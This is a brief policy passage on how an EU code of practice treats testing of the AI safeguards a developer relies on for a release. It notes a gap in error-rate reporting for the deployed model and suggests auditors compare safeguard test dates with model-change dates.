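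The case for testing individual safeguards is stronger where a developer relies on them to justify a release. The EU code's rule fits this well because it lets developers choose their safeguards but requires evidence for the ones their argument depends on. However, the code doesn't require them to report error rates at the threshold in use, on the version of the model that users will get. An auditor can check for outdated evidence without access to activations by comparing the date of each safeguard's last test with the date of the last change to the model.
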